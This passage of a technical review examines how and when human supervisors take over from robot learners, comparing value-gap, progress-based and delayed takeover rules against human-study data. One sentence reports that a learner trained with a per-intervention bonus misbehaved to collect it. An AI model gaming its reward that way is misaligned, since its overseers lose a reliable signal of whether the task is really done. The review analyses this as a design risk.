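| Hits a wall | 4 | 16 | Yes |

Supervisor A considers the wall twice as bad as the cone, and supervisor B four times as bad, but they take over at the same moments. A change has no effect on the record of takeovers if it keeps the tolerated gaps below the margin and the other gaps above it. The takeovers therefore show only which actions the supervisor tolerates in which states (the good-enough set).

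If a researcher already knows the supervisor's values in units of task reward, the takeovers narrow down the margin. For example, if the largest gap the supervisor tolerated is 0.8 and the smallest gap that led to a takeover is 1.3, the margin is between 0.8 and 1.3. AdapMen can similarly state its threshold in units of reward because it fixes the rewards between 0 and 1 from the start. When the supervisor is a person, the estimated margin depends mostly on the assumption that the supervisor's values are the same as the researcher's.

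Noise in the supervisor's decisions adds some information, because takeover frequencies then show how large the gaps are compared with that noise. Under the probit model, an action that triggers a takeover half the time has a gap of c, and one that triggers it 84% of the time has a gap of c + σ. But multiplying the gaps, c and σ by the same positive number changes none of the probabilities, so the frequencies don't determine the size of the gaps in units of task reward.

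*MILE* turns values into log-probabilities, which avoids the problem only by assuming a scale. If a person picks one action eight times as often as another, the model sets the gap to ln 8. A more erratic person with the same preferences might pick it only twice as often, and the model would then set the gap to ln 2. The mental model adds another ambiguity, because a supervisor who seldom steps in may find intervening burdensome or may trust the robot.

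Margins from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same kind of task. For a lunar landing game, Pronovost and colleagues used a margin of 3 and *MILE* uses a cost of 3. The margin is a loss of discounted return and the cost is a difference in log-probability, so the matching numbers are a coincidence.

An experimenter could give the margin a unit by charging supervisors for each takeover in the same units as the task reward. If a charge of 2 stops a supervisor from overriding a particular action, the value gap for that action exceeds the original margin by at most 2. AdapMen, MILE and AIM do not include such a test.

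The missing unit makes no difference to an algorithm whose only objective is to avoid takeovers, since the good-enough set is all it needs. The unit matters when the algorithm has to weigh takeovers against something else. *GAINS*, for example, counts a completed task as worth ten takeovers. The designers chose that ratio, and they could not have learned from the supervisor's takeovers whether it was right.

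## Comparing the rule with recorded human takeovers

Researchers cannot infer a supervisor's value function from takeovers alone, but they can use one from a trained policy and check whether recorded takeovers fit it. If people follow the value-gap rule and judge actions roughly as that function does, the learner's actions should score worse under it when people take over than when they don't. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with people supervising a simulated robot arm and found almost no difference between the two cases.

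### Eight people and a simulated arm

Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised three manipulation tasks (Lift, Can and Square). The 24 training runs contain about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The supervisors watched the arm through two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The learner's skill changed during each run as it trained with HIL-SERL, which rewards only task success.

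To judge the actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task with RLPD, the algorithm underlying RLIF, and rewarded it only for completing the task. The value of an action then depends on how soon success follows. If success gives a reward of 1 and comes n steps later, the action is worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, success in 50 steps is worth 0.61 and success in 60 steps is worth 0.55.

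The team divided the reference value of the learner's action by that of the best action, so a ratio of 1 means the learner could not have done better. The ratios were nearly the same at takeovers and at other steps. But in every participant's data, the reference value had risen less just before takeovers than at other times.

This ratio uses the best action, whereas RLIF's rule uses the supervisor's action, which recordings don't include for steps without a takeover. The best action is a fair substitute if the supervisor is skilled, but it makes the gap look larger than the one in the rule if the supervisor is clumsy.

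There is also reason to expect similar ratios however people decide when to take over. A robot arm makes many small movements, and one wrong movement is usually easy to undo. If the gripper moves the wrong way for one step and the reference policy acts from then on, success comes about two steps late, and the ratio is 0.99², or about 0.98. RLIF's relative rule with a factor of 0.97 would not trigger a takeover in this case, because it does so only when an action delays success by more than about three steps. A learned value function has to be very accurate to detect such small losses.

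The similar ratios could mean that people do not respond to the value of single actions, or that the reference function was too coarse to rank those actions. Either would be a problem for a programmer who wants to simulate a person with such a function.

### Predicting takeovers step by step

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested how well three simple models predict takeovers in held-out human data. The first flags a step when the learner's action is suboptimal under the reference values. The second flags steps at random, at the same rate as people took over. The third, their own progress model, flags a step when the reference value has changed too little, or fallen too much, over a recent window.

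Precision is the share of flagged steps at which the person took over. Recall is the share of takeover steps that the model flagged. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged | Takeover rate on unflagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action suboptimality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 33% | 6.9% |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 29% | 4.6% |

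Random flags are independent of the person's decisions, so their precision equals the overall takeover rate of 8.4%. Out of 10,000 steps, about 837 are takeover steps. The action-suboptimality model flags 45% of these takeover steps, or 376. Since only 11.4% of its flags are correct, it must flag about 3,307 steps in total. The other 6,693 steps contain the remaining 461 takeover steps, a rate of 6.9%.

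Takeovers therefore occur at about 11% of the steps the value-based model flags and 7% of those it doesn't. With RLIF's response probability of 0.95, the figures would be 95% and 5%.

The difference matters most for steps without intervention. About 89% of the flagged steps and 93% of the unflagged ones have no intervention, so observing one such step multiplies the odds of "within the margin" by 0.931/0.886, or about 1.05. For RLIF's simulated supervisor, the factor is 19. About 60 independent steps without human intervention would be needed to match the evidence from one such step with the simulated supervisor, and consecutive steps in a real run are far from independent.

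A takeover is slightly more informative. It is 1.65 times as likely at a flagged step as at an unflagged one, compared with an assumed ratio of 19.

The progress model is clearly better. Takeovers are nearly four times as likely on steps it flags as on steps it doesn't. But it is still a poor predictor, because more than four out of five of its flags are false alarms, and a single step without a flag changes the odds of a takeover by a factor of only about 1.16.

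The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.27 for progress, 0.18 for action suboptimality and 0.08 for random flags. However, the random model is easy to beat on this measure. A model that predicted a takeover at every step would have a precision of 0.084, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.15, and the value-based model is only slightly better than that.

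### What counts as a takeover

The rate of 8.4% does not match the rest of the data. People controlled about 40,000 of 200,000 steps (20%), and Teegavarapu and colleagues do not say which steps count as takeovers in the prediction test.

The rate may count only the steps at which control changed hands. If that rate applied to the whole dataset, there would be about 17,000 takeovers, or roughly eight per attempt, each lasting two or three steps. That could happen if people nudged the arm in short bursts. Alternatively, the held-out data may have contained fewer interventions than the rest.

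In the fitted progress model, the probability of a takeover is 0.599 when progress is poor and 0.377 otherwise. The team says it set these numbers from the rates in the human data, which implies an overall takeover rate of at least 37.7%. Takeover rates of 8%, 20% and at least 37.7% cannot all describe the same event in the same data.

The odds of 1.05 to 1 depend only on the published precision and recall, so they hold for whatever event the test counted, but their meaning is less certain. If the test counted every step under human control, it partly measured how long people kept control, which the value-gap rule is not designed to predict.

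### Corrections that are not improvements

Under a noiseless value-gap rule, every takeover should begin with an action better than the learner's. In the recordings, the human action had the higher reference value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If the two actions were equally likely to be better, the figure would be 50%.

These percentages appear to cover all the steps in a correction, while the rule concerns only the first step. Someone might take over for a good reason and then move the arm awkwardly. Even so, people tracking the value gap closely seem unlikely to choose, so often, an action that the reference function rates no higher than the learner's.

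Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of the corrections in two more ways. For each human action, they estimated the number of steps to success after that action and divided it by the number after the best action:

relative time-to-goal = n(s,a) / n(s,a*).

The best action scores 1 by definition. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, and corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant.

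The score measures the delay caused by a single human action, because the formula assumes that the reference policy acts again from the next step on. An average of 3.16 therefore does not mean that people take three times as long as necessary. If the best action leads to success in 50 steps, a score of 3.16 means that one human movement delayed success by 108 steps. Dropping the object might cause such a delay, but a slightly misdirected movement would not. States close to the goal may raise the average considerably, because the formula divides by the small number of steps remaining. With one step remaining, a wasted step and another to undo it give a score of 3. The reference function may also underrate human actions because its training data contained few like them.

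The other measure scores a whole stretch of human control by dividing the reduction in the estimated number of steps to the goal by the length of the stretch. If a person drives for 20 steps and the estimate falls from 60 steps to 50, the score is 10/20 = 0.5. If the estimate rises to 65 instead, the score is −0.25. By this measure, 30.1% of the stretches ended farther from the goal than they began, and another 52.9% made progress more slowly than the reference policy would have. The remaining 17% scored at least 1, the most any stretch could score if the values were exact.

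This measure is less sensitive to a single odd action, so it is better evidence that human corrections are often poor. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from human takeovers, reports the same problem as *Q-OIL*. It treats the start of each takeover as an adaptation stage, when the operator's control is still noisy. On a whiteboard-erasing task, applying the penalty at the start of the takeover instead of after this stage lowered the success rate from 65% to 50%. Labeling the start of a takeover as good control can therefore mislead the learner, even if the operator recovers well a moment later.

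### Objections to the test

According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. The team had introduced them to an intervention protocol beforehand, so it had probably asked them to do this. If so, we would expect poor progress to predict their takeovers, and the study is weaker evidence of what people would do without such guidance. It would also be weaker evidence both for the progress model and against the value gap, since people told to watch for bad actions might have behaved differently.

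The comparison between the two models was also uneven. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5 for the progress model, and kept the combination with the best F1 score on held-out human data. They do not say whether the prediction table uses different held-out data. They report no such search for the action-suboptimality model, although a different margin would have changed its precision and recall.

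Better tuning would probably not have made the value-gap model predict takeovers well. A margin separates takeovers from other steps only if their value ratios differ, and under the reference values the ratios were nearly the same. Tuning might still narrow the difference between this model and the progress model. The progress model can't have gained much by overfitting, because it has only a few parameters for tens of thousands of steps.

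The objection about whose values the test used is more serious. The value-gap rule concerns how the supervisor values an action, but the test used the values of a policy that had learned the task by itself. The study's results suggest the two can differ. The learner's final policies and the human corrections often favoured different actions in the same state, although both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

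An ideal value function would assign equal values to two equally good grasps, but a learned one may not, because it estimates how well its own policy would do from the resulting position. If that policy grasps only from the right, it may do badly from a position suited to grasping from the left, and the function will then assign a low value to a sensible human action. It may also assign a high value to a movement that looks like a mistake to a person planning to grasp from the left.

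The results are therefore evidence against the combined assumption that people use the value gap and that their values resemble a reinforcement learner's. People may still compare values that differ from a reinforcement learner's. But Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisors also get their values from trained policies, so the study tests the kind of supervisor that researchers use in practice.

Reaction time is another difficulty. A person who notices a bad action and takes over a second later will seem to be responding to a later, harmless action. The action-suboptimality model does not account for this delay, but the fitted progress model looks back nine steps, which may explain part of its advantage.

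The study had only eight participants, all with some experience of remote control. The 200,000 steps do not make up for the small sample, because steps from the same person and run are closely correlated. The main findings held for every participant and task, which helps, but the prediction table has no error bars, so it is unclear how much its figures would change with eight other people.

### Six algorithms under four supervisors

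The second study addressed the more practical question of whether comparing learning algorithms with a simulated supervisor produces the same ranking as comparing them with real people.

Four participants each supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks, Lift and Can, for a total of 48 runs. Runs lasted 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can. The algorithms were HG-DAgger, RLIF, HIL-SERL, BC+RL (which combines imitation and reinforcement learning), and two versions of the team's own Q-OIL, one of which does not imitate the corrections.

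Q-OIL rewards task success and adds a small bonus for every step under human control, on the assumption that even poor corrections point the learner in a useful direction. Such a bonus is risky. Peng and colleagues used a similar reward, and their learner misbehaved to collect it. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value functions. The first learns from task success alone, and the second adds the bonus to the current step but uses the first to value later steps. The bonus therefore makes the correction more attractive without raising the value of the mistakes that led to it.

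With real supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates. HG-DAgger learned something useful but succeeded less often, which Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute to its copying of poor corrections. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time available.

RLIF's failure fits the finding that takeovers carry little information about the value of single actions, but supports it only weakly. HIL-SERL, which gets no reward signal from the timing of takeovers, also failed, and both may have needed more steps. RLIF had also worked with a human supervisor in its designers' robot tests.

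The team then replaced the people with three simulated supervisors that differed in when they took over. One followed the progress model, one took over when the learner's action was suboptimal, and one took over at random times, but as often as people did. All three corrected the learner with a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50 to 70% of the time, to match the quality of human corrections.

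To compare the resulting rankings with the human one, Teegavarapu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. For six algorithms it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 210.

Identical rankings give ρ = 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and a complete reversal gives −1. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly. The other two matched the human ranking less closely, and their scores appear only in a chart. The value-based supervisor favoured HG-DAgger and made HIL-SERL look worse, while HIL-SERL did better under random takeovers.

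A perfect match by chance is more likely than 1 in 720, which would be the probability if all rankings were equally likely. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed with people, so the order between them may mean little, and several of the other algorithms are closely related, so we would expect them to rank near each other. The human ranking also comes from only four people.

Takeover frequency may also confound the comparison. The team matched the random supervisor's takeover rate to the human rate but does not report doing so for the value-based supervisor. HG-DAgger learns only from corrections, so more frequent takeovers could have favoured it regardless of their timing.

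Still, the warning is sound, because the algorithms' ranking changes when the takeover rule changes. A method that performs best under a simulated value-gap supervisor may not perform best with people. This caveat applies to RLIF's simulation results.

### Other records of people stepping in

Other recent studies measured when people step in but did not estimate action values, so they cannot test the rule directly. They still show how much the supervisor's tolerance varies.

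A supervisor's decision to intervene seems to depend on what they have come to expect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes and to correct it by pushing the arm. Each person saw 64 attempts. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of the attempts for half of the participants, and in only 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, although its movements followed a fixed plan.

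People corrected the competent robot earlier. When the robot's movements made its goal easy to read, people stepped in with an average of 16% of the path left for the competent robot and 4% for the incompetent one. When the robot took the most direct path, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues also estimated how far the robot's apparent goal was from the correct one when people corrected it, and found that people tolerated a smaller divergence from the competent robot. They report no such difference for movements that concealed the goal.

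The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and give it more time. They attribute this result to people holding a competent robot to a higher standard and giving an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

In the value-gap rule, the margin seems to shrink as the robot's record improves. A supervisor who is lenient with a poor learner may therefore become stricter as it improves, as AdapMen prescribes for its programmed teacher. But each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study does not show that anyone's tolerance changes during training. The statistical tests also treat about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people.

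The result also fits poorly with *MILE*. In that model, people compare their own action with the one they expect from the robot. Someone who has seen the robot fail three times out of four should expect a worse action, see a larger gap and step in sooner, but the participants waited longer. A higher cost of intervening could account for this, perhaps because people got tired of correcting the robot, but that would be an explanation after the fact.

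Operators' experience also affects their interventions. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, participants could step in once by giving the robot a new waypoint, and until they did, they all saw the same behaviour. If they had all used the same values and margin, without noise, they would have stepped in at the same moment.

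Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. The value-gap rule suggests the reverse, since a less skilled supervisor sees a smaller gap. Familiarity with the robot seems to explain this better than overconfidence among novices, since experienced operators knew that the robot often recovered on its own. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group, but experienced operators rated theirs at 6.8 and still waited. However, there were only five experienced operators, and the analysis treats all 108 interventions as independent.

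In explaining their takeovers, many participants mentioned a robot that had stopped, was stuck against a wall or was returning to places it had already been. One waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. A rule based only on the current state and action cannot easily represent this delay. Neither changes much while the robot is stuck, so a fixed margin implies that the supervisor should step in at once or not at all.

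When Jiang and colleagues continued the simulations from each new waypoint, the novices' early interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered compared with leaving it alone. In one scenario, the robot did better alone. As with the robot arm, people intervened when their actions were not clearly better than the robot's.

The most favourable evidence for a value-gap rule is still *MILE*'s test with ten people, where a noisy version of the rule predicted takeovers better than a neural network did. That result may be compatible with the rule's failure in *Q-OIL*, because *MILE* learns its values from the supervisor's own corrections and non-interventions, while Teegavarapu and colleagues took theirs from a separate reinforcement learner. The fairest test would fit values to each person and then compare how well the value gap and recent progress predict takeovers in the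 same recordings, which neither study did.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also cite research on parents in support of their progress model. *When Bayesians take over* models how parents decide whether to let a struggling child continue or do the task themselves, and compares the model with recorded interactions. In this model, the decision depends on two beliefs, one of which is how likely the child is to succeed. Recent progress is only one kind of evidence for that belief. A parent may step in early if the task is clearly too hard, or wait through a long period without progress if the child has solved similar problems before.

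## One bad action or a stretch of poor progress

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.99. If it is 100 steps away and acts perfectly, the value of its position is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Standing still for one step lowers this value by about 0.004, and doing so for ten steps lowers it by about 0.035.

Under a value-gap rule with a margin of 0.01, the supervisor would never take over from this robot, even if it never moved. The rule compares only the current pair of actions, so the gap is 0.004 at every step and earlier losses don't add up. With a margin of 0.003, the supervisor would take over at the first hesitation, but would still leave alone a robot stuck 200 steps from the goal, where each idle step loses only 0.0013. Under RLIF's relative rule with a factor of 0.97, the supervisor would not take over either, because an idle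 step loses only 1% of the value at any distance from the goal.

The gap is so small because it measures the loss from one robot action, with the reference policy acting from the next step on. But the stuck robot chooses the next action too. If it would stay stuck for another 50 steps without help, leaving it in control loses about 0.14, roughly 40 times the one-step gap.

### Faster control makes the gaps smaller

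The gap also depends on how often the robot acts. Suppose the 100 steps take ten seconds, and an engineer raises the control rate from 10 to 100 actions per second. To keep the loss from a one-second delay the same, the engineer has to raise the discount factor to 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. Standing still for a second loses 0.035, as before, but each of the 100 idle actions loses less than 0.0004.

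Baird (1993) described this problem in *Advantage Updating* for Q-learning, a method that learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. One wrong action in a long series of good ones usually matters little, so the values of different actions in a state are close together. They get closer as the time steps get shorter, and in continuous time they are equal. Small errors in the learned values are then enough to put the actions in the wrong order.

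Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved the result for a general class of systems. In a time step of length Δt, an action earns a reward proportional to Δt and changes the state by an amount roughly proportional to Δt. If the value function is smooth, then

Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(Δt),

where O(Δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to Δt. This holds for every action, so the gap between any two actions shrinks in the same way.

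Both works propose dividing the advantage by Δt to get a rate of loss. For the idle robot, this rate is about 0.037 per second at either control rate. In Baird's simulations of a simple control problem, an algorithm that learned these rates was more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning when the time steps were short or the rewards noisy. Tallec and colleagues tested a modern version on simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, a standard algorithm got worse as the time steps got shorter, while theirs still performed reasonably well.

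A margin therefore makes sense only for a particular control rate. One that suits a robot acting 10 times a second is about ten times too lenient for a robot acting 100 times a second. RLIF's guarantee also weakens at the higher rate, because its bound δε/(1 − γ) grows about tenfold if δ stays the same. The noise in the rule needs adjusting too, because with β = 0.95, the chance of at least one needless takeover in a second of faultless driving rises from 40% to 99%.

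The theorem does not rule out large gaps where the value function jumps. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that has to swing back and forth to gain momentum before it can stand upright. At the boundary between needing one more swing and not needing it, a tiny push can make a large difference. Opening a gripper just before the object is over the bowl is probably similar. A person could respond to a single bad action in such a state and still need to watch longer to notice that a robot is making no progress.

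### Adding up the gaps

The progress model of Teegavarapu and colleagues looks back over the last k steps:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

V* is the state value under the reference policy. The letters δ, α and β have different meanings from those in RLIF. Here δ is a threshold on the change in value, α is the chance of a takeover when progress is poor, and β is the lower chance when progress is adequate.

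This model is closely related to the value gap. Assume that the robot earns no reward during the window and that each action has only one possible outcome. The action value is then the discounted value of the next state, so the advantage at step i is

A_i = γV*(s_{i+1}) − V*(s_i).

Now add up the advantages over the window, discounting each one:

A_{t−k} + γA_{t−k+1} + … + γ^{k−1}A_{t−1} = γ^k V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}).

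All the values in between cancel, as they did in the derivation of RLIF's guarantee. If the supervisor would always take the best action, the value gap is the advantage with its sign reversed. Progress is then below δ exactly when

discounted sum of value gaps > (1 − γ^k)V*(s_t) − δ.

The progress model therefore applies a gap rule to a whole window, with a margin that depends on the current state. Either one terrible action or many mediocre ones can push the gap past that margin.

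The two rules also differ when chance affects the outcome. If an object slips from the gripper through no fault of the robot, the value of the state drops and the progress model counts the drop as poor progress. An action value averages over all possible outcomes, so the gap for that action remains small, although a person would probably step in anyway.

#### A threshold below zero

The fitted model has a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so progress counts as poor only when the value has clearly fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe their finding as people intervening when progress stalls, but a robot that stands still has a change in value of 0, which is above the threshold.

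If success is worth 1, a robot 100 steps from the goal would have to fall back to about 156 steps from it within the window, which could happen if it dropped the object. If the values were exact, such large falls in value would probably be rare. Yet the model flagged about 29% of the held-out steps, so the learned values may fluctuate a lot or have a different scale. A different scale would change these distances, but standing still would still not count as a fall.

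Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test a value-gap rule with a delay, which could have shown how much of the progress model's advantage comes from slow reactions to single bad actions.

#### The same progress counts for less far from the goal

A positive threshold would catch a robot that stands still, but it has a different flaw. The table shows how much the value rises over ten steps when the robot moves towards the goal at full speed and when it makes half that progress.

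| Steps from the goal at the start | Rise at full speed | Rise at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.042 |

With a threshold of 0.02, the model flags a robot that acts perfectly 200 steps from the goal, but not one that moves at half speed 20 steps away. It flags perfect behaviour anywhere beyond about 166 steps. Lowering the threshold increases this distance, but any positive threshold will flag perfect behaviour far enough from the goal.

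The fitted negative threshold has the opposite problem. Beyond about 184 steps, the value is less than 0.158, so it cannot fall by that much and nothing the robot does can trigger the flag. This hardly matters on tasks that take only 100 steps, but it could on longer ones.

The score that Teegavarapu and colleagues gave to stretches of human control avoids both problems, because it counts progress in steps gained:

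progress per step = (1/k) × log_γ [V*(s_{t−k}) / V*(s_t)].

A takeover rule could use a threshold on this score, which does not depend on the distance to the goal. But the rule would need accurate values far from the goal, because an error of 0.01 in the value shifts the estimated distance by about one step when the robot is 20 steps away and by more than seven when it is 200 steps away.

### Late takeovers

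Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, build the supervisor's reaction time into the takeover rule. In their model, the supervisor takes over at step t if the state and action k steps earlier carried too high a risk of catastrophic damage. The delay k is unknown to the algorithm. In one sequence of seven images from their driving simulator, the car is already out of its lane in the first, but the person does not take over until the fourth.

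With a ten-step delay, the supervisor still responds to a single action, whereas with a ten-step window, the supervisor responds to all ten actions together.

EIL handles late takeovers by marking the preceding steps as bad, so the learner gets examples of what to avoid but not of what to do. Bi and colleagues replace the learner's recent actions with estimates of what the supervisor would have wanted. They take an earlier action that they assume was still good and interpolate between it and the supervisor's first correction. If the steering was at 0 four steps before the takeover and the supervisor steers to −0.4, a straight-line interpolation gives −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 for the steps in between. These estimates will be wrong if the right response was a sharp turn at the start.

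Their other remedy divides the policy into two parts, one that chooses a goal a few steps ahead and one that steers towards it. Even if the supervisor reacts late, the car may be back on course by the time it reaches the goal, so the delay affects the goal less than it affects the steering commands. Goals five steps (1.25 seconds) ahead worked best. With both remedies, the car drove farther and longer between interventions than with either one alone.

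Supervisors can take over late for reasons other than reaction time, so no fixed delay can describe every case. Zhu and colleagues mention distraction, small errors that become noticeable only after they accumulate, and growing trust that the learner will recover. While they were collecting their driving data, a supervisor sometimes watched a mistake develop to see whether the car would correct itself, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

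Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, on a four-level scale that runs from a minor mistake to a crash that has happened or is unavoidable. Their algorithm learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that ended in a takeover. On the highway task, the learner covered about 930 units of distance, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. The distance fell to about 700 when the algorithm used the tolerance the supervisor was meant to have instead of the supervisor's own ratings. People can apparently give useful information about their delays that the takeovers alone do not contain.

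Late takeovers also make worse training data. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid robot on three equal-sized sets of corrections from a software supervisor. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Their explanation is that a late correction shows how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it. In tests by Pronovost and colleagues, RLIF almost never succeeded with the longest delays.

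### Taking control and giving it back

EIL's simulated supervisor uses one threshold for both taking and returning control, while AIM uses two. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) also uses two, but it is robot-gated and compares actions instead of values. It extends Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts whether the learner's action is too far from the supervisor's.

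LazyDAgger uses the same kind of prediction to call the supervisor. Once the supervisor is in control, the system can measure the distance between the two actions directly and returns control only when this distance falls below a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, a range called a hysteresis band, whoever has control keeps it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

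The band reduces how often control switches between the learner and the supervisor. Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's workload as the number of actions the supervisor takes plus L units of time for every switch. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each give a workload of 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

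On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. On the third task, however, SafeDAgger used far fewer supervisor actions, so LazyDAgger reduced the total workload only if a switch took more time than 7.6 actions. SafeDAgger's learner also performed worse on that task, possibly because its interventions ended too early. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions to make the data cover more states, which may have contributed to the results.

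A person who has made the effort to take over may also want to be sure that the learner is safe before handing back control. For example, someone might take over when the value gap exceeds 1 but hand back control only when it is below 0.2. At a gap of 0.5, either the person or the learner could then be driving, depending on who was in control a moment before, and no rule with a single threshold could predict both cases correctly. LazyDAgger shows that two thresholds are a sensible design, but the program decides when to switch control, so the results provide little evidence about whether people follow such a rule.

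### When parents take over

*When Bayesians take over* models a parent who has to consider what will happen if the child keeps trying, just as a supervisor has to with a stuck robot.

Each second, the child completes the task with probability p, which the parent does not know. The parent's belief about p is a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. It has parameters a and b and mean m = a/(a + b). Every failed attempt adds 1 to b, so the parent becomes less optimistic.

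Waiting costs c per second. A success by the child is worth R_child, and a takeover is worth R_parent. R_child is larger because it can include what the child learns and the satisfaction of succeeding alone. The parent lets the child continue as long as

−c + m × R_child + (1 − m) × V_next ≥ R_parent,

where V_next is the value of facing the same choice after another failure.

Since m falls with every failure, this condition is equivalent to a simpler one:

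m ≥ c / (R_child − R_parent).

If another attempt is not worth waiting for now, it will be worth even less after the next failure. Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, so the parent initially expects a 20% chance of success per attempt. If waiting carries a penalty of 1 and a success by the child is worth 10 more than a takeover, the parent needs a chance of at least 10% to keep waiting and takes over after 6 failures. If the extra value is 20, the parent takes over after 16 failures. A parent who starts with a = 2 and b = 8 has the same initial expectation but a firmer belief, and takes over after 11 failures when the extra value is 10.

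The model thus has no separate threshold for learning, because expected learning is part of the value to which its threshold applies. The child's skill stays fixed during the task, so learning enters only as a bonus for succeeding alone. The parent's estimate of that skill does change.

#### Sixty families and some hockey gear

To test the model, the researchers asked 60 parents and their four- or five-year-old children to dress the child in hockey clothes. The task had 11 parts, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard. A separate group of 20 children had done the task alone, and the researchers used their average time on each part to measure its difficulty. Half of the parents first read a note saying that getting dressed helps children develop life skills. The others read that it would help the child interact with the museum where the study took place.

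Parents took over more when they considered their child less capable, when the part was harder, and when the note had not mentioned learning. All three effects were statistically significant. Difficulty mainly affected parents with a low opinion of their child's skill and had no clear effect on those with a high opinion.

These results support the idea that parents weigh the chance of success against the drawbacks and benefits of waiting, including the benefit of learning, but they give much less support to the exact rule. The researchers recorded which parts the parents completed but did not use the timing of the takeovers, so the experiment did not test whether parents step in after a certain number of failed attempts. Parents also rated their child's skill after the task, and having helped a lot may have lowered their ratings.

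The fitted model also makes some implausible assumptions. It gives a success by the child a value of 1 and adds 20 if the parent has read the note about learning, which is a very large effect for a short note. It converts the skill ratings into probabilities by raising the true chance of success to a power. For a part that takes 30 seconds on average, a parent who rates the child 3 out of 5 starts by estimating the chance of success at 1 in 27,000 per second, which means the child would need about seven and a half hours.

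The researchers compared the full model with versions that left out skill or difficulty and with one in which experts took over at a fixed rate. Only the full model reproduced the overall pattern. They did not test a rule with separate thresholds for value and learning, or one based on recent progress, so they could not rule out either.

The effect of skill is also hard to reconcile with the robot-arm experiment in which people waited longer before correcting the less competent robot. However, that experiment measured the timing of takeovers, while the other study counted them.
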